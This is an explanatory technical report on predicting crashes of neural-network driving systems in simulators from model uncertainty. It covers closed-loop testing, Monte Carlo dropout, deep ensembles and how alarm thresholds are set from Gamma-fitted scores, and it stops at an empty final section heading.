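# Predicting failures of automated driving systems in simulation from model uncertainty

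## What is being predicted, and how simulated driving tests work

An automated driving system is software that drives a car in place of a person. In much current research, its core is a neural network, a program that engineers fit to many recorded examples. The network takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a short path to follow. It produces an output even when an image bears little resemblance to those examples, and the output alone doesn't show whether it can be trusted. Researchers can compute an uncertainty score for each camera frame by running the network several times with small random changes, or by running several networks on the same frame. The score is high when the predictions disagree. The question is whether it rises in the seconds before the car leaves the road or hits something, early enough for an alarm to be useful.

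Testing whether model uncertainty predicts failures takes many crashes, so nearly all of this work happens in simulators. Some scenes are also too dangerous to stage in the real world. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which describes an open driving simulator, gives the example of a child running into the road.

### One frame through a closed-loop test

The usual test subject is DAVE-2, a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it on about 72 hours of recorded driving to reproduce a human driver's steering from camera images. The network is small, with nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. The first layer normalises the image, five convolutional layers extract visual patterns such as road edges, and the last three turn those patterns into a single number,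 the inverse of the turning radius. The network outputs the inverse because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight, whereas its inverse passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

In a simulated driving test, the simulator renders the image a front camera would record from the car's position and passes it to the network, which returns a steering command. A vehicle model, a few equations of motion, then uses that command to move the car forward by a fraction of a second. The simulator renders the next image from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats until the car finishes the lap or fails. This is a closed loop, because the network's outputs determine its later inputs.

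The equations show how a failure builds up. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, use a common version called the kinematic bicycle model. For a car with speed v, wheelbase L and steering angle δ, the heading θ changes at the rate

dθ/dt = (v / L) · tan δ

and the car moves at speed v along that heading. Take a car at 30 mph with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, and give it a steering error of half a degree. Over one frame, at 30 frames a second, the error turns the car by less than a tenth of a degree. If nothing corrects it, though, the sideways drift grows roughly with the square of time: about 0.3 metres after one second and 1.2 metres after two. Bojarski and colleagues treated one metre from the lane centre as the point where a human would have to step in. In their simulator they reset the car there, charged six seconds for each such intervention, and reported the remaining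 share of the time as the car's "autonomy". Ten interventions in ten minutes give 90%.

Drift also changes what the camera records. Careful human drivers rarely drift half out of their lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added artificially shifted and rotated views to the training set, each paired with the steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They write that without these views the car would slowly drift off the road.

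### Systems and simulators

DAVE-2 is a lane-keeping network that uses camera images to steer the car along its lane and does little else. An end-to-end planner is also a single trained system that takes camera images, but it outputs a path, typically a series of waypoints for the next few seconds, and must handle other vehicles. A modular system uses separate components for perception, prediction, planning and control, each passing its output to the next.

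Udacity's simulator offers closed tracks for lane keeping and lets researchers change the weather. CARLA provides whole towns with junctions, other cars and pedestrians, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard research platform. NeuroNCAP renders realistic camera images with a neural network trained on recordings of real drives, and adds another vehicle on a collision course.

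### Why recorded data will not do

In an open-loop test, which software engineers often call "offline", researchers feed the network recorded images and compare each output with what the human driver did at that moment. The outputs don't control a car, so they don't affect which images come next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes such tests as inexpensive and reproducible, but notes that they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system recovers from them.

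In open loop, the half-degree error above is the same tiny number on every frame, so the average looks excellent. In closed loop, it takes the car out of its lane in two seconds. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two networks with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. In the steering experiments of *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), large open-loop errors always went with severe safety violations in closed loop, but open-loop testing missed many of the violations that closed-loop testing exposed. A good open-loop result is therefore much less informative than a bad one.

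The gap persists in newer systems. Ljungbergh and colleagues first tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, on 14 recorded sequences of ordinary driving. Over a three-second horizon, the plans lay on average 1.0 to 1.2 metres from the path the human took, and at most about 0.2% of them hit anything. The team then let the planners control the car in simulation and put a vehicle on a collision course. In their original configurations, UniAD crashed in 69% of runs and VAD in 93%. The second test also replaced ordinary scenes with emergencies, which surely explains some of the increase. But against a stationary car, a simple rule that braked whenever the planners' own object detections showed something less than two seconds ahead crashed in fewer than 10% of runs, compared with 88% and 96% for the two networks' raw plans. So the planners had mostly detected the obstacle but did not plan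 around it.

Open-loop scoring is improving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), another survey, reports that open-loop scores that include safety checks can track closed-loop results better than distance from the human path does, although the two kinds of test still rank some systems differently. Some closed-loop tests are only partly interactive. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from real traffic recordings, the tested car moves freely while every other vehicle replays its recorded path without reacting. The colliding vehicle in NeuroNCAP also follows a fixed path.

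Closed-loop testing is nearly indispensable for predicting failures. An open-loop recording shows only where the network's outputs differ from the actions of a human who drove safely, so it contains no network failures to predict.

### What counts as a failure

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana, Weiss and Tonella, 2019) says that a driving network misbehaves when its outputs make the car violate its requirements. The paper judges the outcome of a series of outputs rather than each steering angle, because the best angle for a new stretch of road is generally unknown. Even if it were known, there would be no obvious point at which a deviation becomes an error. The definition could cover jerky steering, but the paper counts only collisions and episodes in which the car leaves the road, which a simulator can detect unambiguously. This report uses "failure"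 in the same sense.

Experimenters need many failures, and they have two main ways of provoking them. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) use both in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They start from nominal conditions, which are the ones the network was trained for, in this case a sunny track.

One way to test a driving network is to change the simulated conditions, for example by training it only in sunshine and then running it on the same track in fog or in snow at night. This difference between the training inputs and the test inputs is called distribution shift. A single image far from the training data, such as a dark road under snow, is called out-of-distribution.

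The other way to cause failures is to use a mutant, a driving network with a deliberate fault, such as too little training. Mutants sometimes leave the road even in full sunshine. They resemble the many imperfect versions that engineers train, test and retrain during development. They are also a useful check on a failure predictor because the images look normal, so a detector that only recognises strange weather can't predict these failures.

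### Two kinds of uncertainty

A network's predictions can be uncertain for different reasons. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) sets out the standard distinction between these reasons for networks that process images.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an over-exposed image. If glare from a low sun has washed out the lane markings, collecting more images with the same glare will not recover them.

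Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) give the example of a network trained only on motorways that receives an image of a dirt track. The network will still return a steering angle, ideally with a high uncertainty score. Some training on dirt tracks should lower that score.

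The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for failure prediction. Kendall and Gal argue that epistemic uncertainty, unlike aleatoric uncertainty alone, can identify inputs from outside the training data. They also observe that large training sets remove most epistemic uncertainty, which is a reason to model aleatoric uncertainty instead in vision benchmarks. But the same property makes epistemic uncertainty nearly ideal for a failure alarm, because the alarm's score should be low on familiar roads and rise on unfamiliar ones.

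Mutants fit the scheme less neatly. Too little training data is plainly a lack of knowledge, but a badly chosen training setting might cause errors without increasing the network's uncertainty. No definition guarantees that the uncertainty score will reflect such errors.

### The hypothesis, and what a warning is for

The hypothesis is that high uncertainty precedes failure, so a threshold on the uncertainty score can give a warning in time. The experimenter records scores while the car drives safely in nominal conditions, sets a threshold that those scores seldom exceed, and sounds an alarm whenever a later score exceeds it. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no examples of failure, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a car might crash.

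The hypothesis could be false in several ways. The network may steer off the road while all its predictions closely agree. The uncertainty score may jump in light rain that the car handles without trouble, causing a false alarm. Or the score may rise only once the wheels reach the edge of the road, which may be too late to prevent a failure. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier simulator work in which three seconds' warning, or about 40 metres at 30 mph, was enough to avoid a failure.

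How much these errors matter depends on the use. In simulation, a warning can help testers find conditions in which the system is close to failing, and can let them cut short a run that is heading for a crash. A false alarm wastes some computing time, and a missed failure does little more harm, because the simulator records the crash anyway. On the road, a warning would trigger a fallback in which the system asks a human to take over or automatically brings the car to a safe state. A missed failure can then kill someone, while false alarms, according to Stocco and Calzana, may cause discomfort and spoil the drive. Using these warnings on the road therefore requires much stronger evidence than using them in testing.

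### Where the idea came from

In May 2016 a driver died when his Tesla's Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a truck from a bright sky. Two 2017 papers, by Kendall and Gal and by McAllister and colleagues, used the crash to motivate Bayesian deep learning, which replaces a network's fixed parameters with probability distributions to produce a spread of outputs for each image. Kendall and Gal suggest that a high uncertainty score on the mistaken prediction might have averted the disaster. That may be right, but it assumes the score would have been high, which needs to be tested.

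McAllister and colleagues mainly considered modular systems. In their example, a perception component misses an oncoming car's indicator but passes on its uncertainty, so later components can account for the possibility that the car will turn across the road. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues applied the idea to end-to-end steering, using modified versions of DAVE-2 (by then renamed PilotNet) in the Udacity simulator. One of their uncertainty measures peaked between about one and five seconds before the crashes they recorded. They called the results preliminary, and the networks drove poorly, crashing up to twice a lap on average even without bad weather.

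Stocco and Calzana turned failure prediction into a software-testing problem in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at a software engineering conference in 2020. They added rain, snow and darkness to the simulator under controlled conditions, then counted how many failures an alarm predicted and how often it went off when no failure followed. Their tool, SelfOracle, estimated how unfamiliar the camera images were and did not use the steering network's internal workings. In 2024, Grewal and colleagues used the same test bed to predict failures from the steering network's own uncertainty, which they estimated with Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

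## How Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and other estimators work

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions for a frame from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, and a deep ensemble gets them from several networks trained separately. Both methods approximate a calculation in Bayesian statistics that is impossible to carry out exactly.

### An average over every possible network

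Training normally yields a single set of weights, the adjustable parameters of the network, but many other sets would fit the same recordings about equally well. Because they all fit the recordings, networks with these different weights steer in much the same way on similar roads, but they may steer differently on other roads. The Bayesian approach uses all of these networks and counts each one's prediction in proportion to how plausible its weights are given the data.

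Let w stand for the weights, D for the training data, x for a camera image and y for the steering command. A prior distribution p(w) says how plausible each set of weights is before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior distribution,

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

where p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the recorded steering. The prediction for a new image is then an average over the posterior:

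p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) stress in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that the equation is uncontroversial because it follows from the basic rules of probability. The distribution is about as narrow as the noise in the recorded steering allows when all the plausible networks predict similar steering for an image, and wider when they disagree.

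The integral is hard to compute because it runs over every possible set of weights. Trying just ten values for each of DAVE-2's roughly 250,000 weights would mean checking 10 to the power 250,000 networks. The denominator p(D) is another integral over the same space. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* that the non-linear layers of a neural network also rule out an analytic solution.

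Most practical methods therefore replace the integral with a short sum over T sets of weights,

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y | x, w_t)

and differ in where those weights come from. (Some cheaper estimators skip the sum and get a score from a single pass.) Ordinary training is the crudest version, with T = 1 and only the best-fitting weights. One network can't disagree with itself, so the information about uncertainty in the weights is lost.

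### Sampling the posterior, or fitting a simpler one

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws network weights from the posterior itself. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, in which each sample is a random modification of the previous one. Over a long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

The moves come from mechanics. Picture the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is −log [p(D | w) p(w)], so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm repeats three steps:

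1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its frictionless path for a fixed number of small steps, using the slope of the landscape at each one.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H is the height plus the kinetic energy. Otherwise, count the old position again.

On an exact path, H would stay constant and the algorithm would accept every end point. The third step corrects for the errors that come from simulating the path in finite increments. The algorithm doesn't need p(D), which is hard to compute, because p(D) only shifts the energy by the same amount everywhere.

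Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no assumption about the posterior's shape, and its samples approach the true posterior as the chain grows. But each small step requires computing a gradient over the training data, and a chain needs many samples. Michelmore and colleagues took ten steps per sample and applied the method only to the last four layers of a steering network derived from DAVE-2. The earlier layers, which extract the visual features, kept fixed weights, so even their most exact estimator left out uncertainty about the features.

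Mean-field variational inference gives up exactness from the start. It chooses a family of simple distributions q(w), usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and searches the family for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / p(w | D)] dw

which is zero only when the two distributions match. Here too p(D) contributes only a constant, so minimising the divergence amounts to minimising

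−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second is small when q stays close to the prior. Ordinary gradient descent can minimize this loss, and sampling from the trained q takes little compute.

Approximating the posterior with a product of independent normal distributions has drawbacks. Each weight needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*). The approximation also has a single peak and cannot represent correlations between weights. The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, so the search usually settles around one and misses the rest.

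### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step it randomly switches off some of the network's units, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to a form of variational inference, so a network trained this way provides an approximate posterior without extra training.

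Their derivation starts from an unusual choice of q. Each layer's weight matrix is a learned matrix M with randomly zeroed columns:

W = M · diag(z), where each z_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the dropout rate is 1 − p, although many papers write p for the dropout rate itself. With this q, a single random draw of z for each training example replaces the integral in the first term of the variational objective above. For steering, with normally distributed noise, that term becomes the squared error of a network with some units switched off. The second term becomes approximately weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Together they form the loss that engineers already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. Strictly, q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions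 that the network approximates.

To score a frame, leave dropout on and run the network T times. If ŷ_t is the steering command on pass t, the prediction and its variance are

ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ȳ²

The last two terms of the variance measure the spread of the T commands. The first term, 1/τ, is a constant noise level. Here τ = p·l² / (2Nλ), where N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight decay and l is a length-scale in the prior. Since 1/τ is the same for every image, it can't help distinguish dangerous images from safe ones. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2018) and the lane-keeping study by Grewal and colleagues both leave it out and use only the spread.

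Grewal and colleagues also write, mistakenly, that Monte Carlo dropout rests on the principle of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Both methods are called "Monte Carlo" because they draw random samples, but dropout has no chain. Each pass switches off units independently of the last, and all the passes sample the q that training has already fixed. More dropout passes therefore only measure q more precisely, however well or badly it approximates the true posterior, whereas a longer Markov chain gets closer to the posterior itself.

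More passes make the score more precise but don't change its typical size. If the commands are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the variance estimated from T passes is about √(2/(T − 1)) of its value, which is 47% for ten passes, 25% for 32 and 13% for 128. Because the method picks new random units to drop for every frame, this error makes the score fluctuate even when the road doesn't change. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. Grewal and colleagues tried from 2 to 128 passes.

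A higher dropout rate removes more units on each pass, which tends to increase the spread but also makes the driving worse. Grewal and colleagues tested rates from 5% to 35% after finding that networks with rates above 40% could not complete a lap. The choice of which units to drop also matters. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring units respond to overlapping patches of road, so the network can recover much of a dropped unit's information from its neighbours. Amini and colleagues instead dropped whole feature maps, which are sets of units that respond to the same pattern across the image. They trained on more than seven hours of driving in a converted Toyota Prius. On their measure of error relative to estimated uncertainty, where lower is better, whole-map dropout scored 1.74 and ordinary dropout 2.67.

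### What dropout variance measures

In 2016 Ian Osband objected that the spread of dropout predictions depends partly on the dropout rate, which the engineer chooses, and need not shrink as the training data grow, though a measure of epistemic uncertainty should.

An invented network with one weight makes the point. Suppose the correct output is a·x, and the network computes w·z·x, where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When z is 0 the output is zero whatever the weight, so training can only improve the other case, and it settles on w = a. The variance of the output is then

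p(1 − p) · a²x²

This formula does not include the number of training examples, so adding more would not change the variance. But raising the dropout rate from 10% to 20% would increase the variance from 0.09 a²x² to 0.16 a²x².

The objection is weaker for real networks, which have thousands of units. The expected squared error under dropout equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance, so training directly penalises variance on the training images. The network can reduce this variance by sharing a signal among many units. With a hundred units carrying the same signal at a 10% dropout rate, the best weights bring the variance down to about 0.0011 a²x², roughly an eightieth of the one-unit value. This reduction still comes from having more units rather than more data. Training doesn't penalise variance on images outside the training set, which gives a reason to expect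 a higher score in snow than in sunshine, even if neither score is a true measure of missing knowledge.

Some experimental results also count against the objection. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with dropout rates of 10% and 20% on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The higher rate gave more uncertainty early in training, but by the end both rates gave almost the same uncertainty. This was one type of network on one small dataset. In the same experiments, the spread also depended on the network's design. Far from the data, it kept growing in networks with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, but levelled off in networks with tanh units, whose output is bounded.

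Amini and colleagues found higher variance on tight turns, which had fewer training examples, and took this as support for the general rule that uncertainty rises as data become scarce. This support is weaker than it looks because, in the one-weight network, variance grows with the square of the output regardless of the amount of data. Sharp steering would therefore produce higher variance even if most of the training examples were tight turns. To separate the two explanations, one would have to add data on tight turns and see whether the variance fell.

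Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and that a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) learns the rate during training along with the weights, which answers this objection at least in part. Michelmore and colleagues used this method on the last three dropout layers of their steering network, where the rates settled at 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08. Grewal and colleagues instead set the rates by hand and compared the results.

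The more recent *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) compares each dropout pass to a network trained on a different sample of the data. If so, the spread across passes would depend on the data after all, but the paper acknowledges that switching off units after training does not perfectly reproduce the effect of training on different subsets.

The objection matters less for a failure alarm than for the theory. If a higher dropout rate doubled every score, the threshold set in nominal conditions would double too, and the same frames would set off the alarm. The alarm becomes less reliable when the score varies for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a sharp but familiar bend.

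### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative. The original recipe has two parts, and driving studies don't always use both.

The first part changes what each network outputs. Instead of a steering command alone, the network outputs a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) for each image. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood,

½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

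plus a constant. Where the recorded steering is hard to predict, a larger σ² shrinks the second term. The first term makes a large σ² costly everywhere else. The network thus learns a noise level for each image, which is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

The second part is to train M such networks separately. All of them have the same design and use the whole training set, but each starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this was enough to make the networks differ. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, since such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. (They also suggest adding slightly distorted copies of the inputs during training, an optional step that made little difference in their regression tests.)

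The ensemble's prediction is the mean of the members' means, μ* = (1/M) Σ μ_m, and its variance is

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + [ (1/M) Σ μ_m² − μ*² ]

The first term is the average learned noise. The bracketed term measures the disagreement between members and has the same form as the spread across dropout passes.

Grewal and colleagues trained their ensemble members on squared error alone. Each network outputs a steering command but no noise variance σ², so their uncertainty score is only the variance of the members' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned against this. They trained five networks on squared error to predict the release years of songs, then used the variance of the predictions to build intervals meant to contain 80% of the true answers. The intervals contained 20%. When the networks also learned σ², the stated and observed percentages nearly matched. On a small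 dataset of Boston house prices, a single network that learned σ² had an average negative log-likelihood of 2.55 (lower is better), against 10.61 for ten networks that did not.

So disagreement alone is a poor estimate of how large the error will be. It could still make a good alarm, since an alarm only needs scores to be higher before failures than at other times. Leaving out the noise term may even improve the alarm, because noise that is always present can hide a change in disagreement.

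More members make the disagreement estimate more precise, as more passes do for dropout. With five members, the same formula gives a standard error of about 71% of the variance. But the same five networks process every frame, so the score doesn't change unless the image does. More members also improve the average prediction, with diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reduced the classification error from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. They recommend five as a default. Grewal and colleagues tried ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

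### Five networks on three frames

In a hypothetical ensemble, five networks trained on squared error each output a steering command between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and the car steers by their mean.

| Frame | The five commands | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| Snow | 0.10, −0.05, 0.22, 0.01, −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.0147 |
| Snow, shared error | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

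In sunshine the commands differ from their mean by at most 0.01. Averaging the squares of the five differences gives a variance of 0.00004. In the first snow frame the variance is about 0.0147, some 370 times as high. The mean command only changes from 0.02 to 0.03, which nobody watching the steering wheel would notice, but any reasonable threshold on the variance would trigger an alarm.

A learned noise term would reduce the contrast. If each member predicted a noise variance of 0.0004 on both frames, the total variances would be 0.00044 and 0.0151, and their ratio would fall from about 370 to 34.

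In the last frame all five networks make the same mistake. Suppose the correct command in both snow frames is −0.05. The car's error is then 0.08 in the first snow frame and 0.20 in the second, yet the alarm sounds for the smaller error and stays silent for the larger one. The reason is an identity that holds for any set of predictions y_m and any correct answer y:

(1/M) Σ (y_m − y)² = (ȳ − y)² + variance

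The average squared error of the ensemble's members equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus their disagreement, measured as the variance around that mean. The car's path depends on the error of the mean, but the uncertainty score contains only the disagreement. Disagreement indicates error only to the extent that the members err in different ways.

Ensemble members may well make the same errors, because they share a design, a training set and a loss, and differ only in their random starting points and the order of the training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble only on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The members generally disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but they agreed closely on the letter "I", because it looks like a 1. A line of tar that resembles a lane marking could have the same effect on an ensemble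 of steering networks.

Ambiguous training data can also produce a shared error. Michelmore and colleagues describe a car approaching an obstacle that it could pass on either side. If half the recorded drivers passed on each side, the command with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of left and right, which steers straight into the obstacle. Networks trained on squared error learn this mean, so every ensemble member would output "straight ahead" with hardly any disagreement. A learned noise term would help here because σ² would be large, but it would not help with the tar line, where nothing in the training data marked the image as ambiguous.

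### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called deep ensembles non-Bayesian. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one set of weights is correct and converges on it as data arrive, whereas an ensemble combines several models into a more powerful one.

Wilson and Izmailov accept the distinction for some kinds of ensemble, but not for deep ensembles. The members of a deep ensemble are all attempts to fit the same network to the same data, so with enough data they too should converge on a single answer. More importantly, the goal is to compute the predictive integral, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. A second set of weights that produces nearly the same steering as the first adds little to the sum. Separately trained networks tend to settle in different valleys of the loss and behave differently, so a few of them can cover more of the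 integral than many samples from a single valley. This argument rests on the definition in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), which distinguishes Bayesian methods by their averaging over weights instead of picking the best ones, not by their use of a prior or Bayes' rule.

Wilson and Izmailov compared a deep ensemble with mean-field variational inference on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute a near-exact predictive distribution. The ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that distribution than the variational method, which was badly overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data. Drawing more samples from the variational method hardly helped. The result is persuasive evidence of that method's weakness, but it is less informative about steering networks, for which nobody has a near-exact distribution to compare with.

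Later work made the relation precise. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, start from one objective for a distribution Q over weights:

L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ · D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the training loss, P a reference distribution such as a prior, and D a measure of how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D the KL divergence and λ = 1, the best Q is the Bayesian posterior. Restricting Q to a simple family gives variational inference. Setting λ = 0 removes the prior, and running gradient descent from random starting points then gives a deep ensemble.

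The two methods are therefore related but have different targets. Wild and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a member ends up in a given minimum of the loss with probability equal to the share of random starting points that lead there, regardless of how well that minimum fits the data. If 70% of starting points lead to a mediocre solution, about 70% of a large ensemble's members will end up there, even if the posterior puts nearly all its probability on a better one. They conclude that a plain ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word".

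They also show that restoring the KL term repairs it. The term adds a pull towards the prior and random noise to each member's training, and in the long run the members become samples from the distribution that minimises L. On eight regression datasets, however, neither this version nor one that also pushes the members apart consistently beat the plain ensemble. Wild and colleagues explain that there are far more minima than networks in an ensemble, so each member settles in its own minimum and stays there, with or without the correction.

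Other papers argue in different ways that deep ensembles are Bayesian. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior with a spike at each solution that training found. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) applies the label in its title only to ensembles whose members repel each other during training. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) interprets deep ensembles as a form of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data.

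Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian depends largely on the definition. They can if a Bayesian method only has to approximate the predictive integral reasonably well, but not if its samples must follow the posterior. In the driving literature, Grewal and colleagues write that a deep ensemble with many members becomes a precise implementation of a Bayesian neural network, but the theorem of Wild and colleagues contradicts this. Adding members gives a more accurate estimate of the distribution of networks that training produces, which need not match the posterior. If training nearly always leads to the same wrong response to a snowy road, the outputs of 120 networks will vary as little on that road as the outputs of five.

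## How a score becomes an alarm, and how alarms are graded

An uncertainty score can signal danger only by comparison with other scores. The variance of 0.0147 in the snow frame above, for example, is high compared with the sunny frame's 0.00004. An alarm therefore needs a threshold. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana built with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella, introduced the basic method of setting one by fitting a probability distribution to the scores from nominal driving.

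### From scores to a threshold

SelfOracle gets its score from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The score is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar scenes. If the pixel errors are roughly normal, the sum of their squares approximately follows a Gamma distribution, with density

f(s) = β^α · s^(α−1) · e^(−βs) / Γ(α), for s > 0

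Here α sets the shape of the curve, β its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The distribution covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right. Stocco and Calzana fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α and β that make the recorded scores most probable. The threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate ε is then

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F(s) is the fitted probability of a score below s. In their example α is 15 and β is 392, so the mean score is 0.038. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.065. Later studies quote 1 − ε, the confidence level, which is 0.99 here.

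A single odd frame can produce a high score without affecting the driving much, so SelfOracle averaged the most recent scores. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead divided the scores into non-overlapping windows and tested both the mean and the maximum as the score for each window. Its own scores came from maps of the pixels that most influence the steering network. Its best version had an average F3 score (a grade explained below) of 85% with the maximum and 61% with the mean. SelfOracle also did better with the maximum, at 57% compared with 39%. A short spike may be the only warning, and a mean dilutes it. For example, if eleven frames score 1 and the twelfth scores 13, the maximum is 13 but the mean is 2.

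Grewal and colleagues kept the maximum and replaced the score with the variance from dropout or an ensemble. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Drive a lap in nominal conditions and record the score for every frame.
2. Split the lap into windows and keep the highest score in each.
3. Fit a Gamma distribution to these maxima.
4. Set the threshold at the chosen quantile, such as 0.99.
5. In a test run, raise an alarm whenever a window's maximum exceeds the threshold.

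The fit has to use the maxima because a window exceeds a threshold if any of its frames does. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of exceeding it, a window of 12 frames has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. For the same reason, windows in the nominal lap and the test run should be equally long. Earlier studies used 15 frames, which last 1.25 seconds at 12 frames a second but half a second at 30. Grewal and colleagues worked out the actual frame rate of each simulation, because different machines had recorded their three benchmarks.

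The argument for a Gamma distribution is weaker here than it was for SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues chose it for ThirdEye simply because their scores were positive. For dropout, the variance of normally distributed commands follows a Gamma distribution on a single frame, but the typical spread changes along the road, and taking the maximum changes the distribution again. Statisticians usually model maxima with extreme-value distributions. A Gamma curve may still fit well enough, but this has to be checked against the data.

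### Confidence levels in driving time

With one-second windows, each confidence level corresponds to an average time between false alarms. Grewal and colleagues tried the five levels in the table. The last column shows what each threshold would be if the window scores followed the distribution in the SelfOracle example.

| Confidence level | Share of nominal windows with an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Example threshold |
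|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 20 seconds | 0.056 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 seconds | 0.065 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 17 minutes | 0.076 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 2.8 hours | 0.086 |
| 0.99999 | 0.001% | 28 hours | 0.096 |

At 0.99, a driver on a familiar sunny road would get a false alarm every 100 seconds. At 0.99999, the car would travel more than 800 miles at 30 mph between false alarms. But a higher threshold also misses more failures. Stocco and Calzana found that below a false-alarm rate of 1%, SelfOracle caught too few failures to be useful.

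Moving from 0.99 to 0.99999 cuts the expected number of false alarms by a factor of 1,000 but raises the threshold by less than half. A small error in the shape of the fitted tail therefore makes a large difference to the number of false alarms. If the true scores followed a lognormal distribution, another common skewed curve, with the same mean and variance as the example, about 1.4% of windows would exceed the 0.99 threshold, close to the expected 1%. But the 0.99999 threshold would produce about nine times as many false alarms as expected, one every three hours instead of every 28.

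### What one nominal lap can verify

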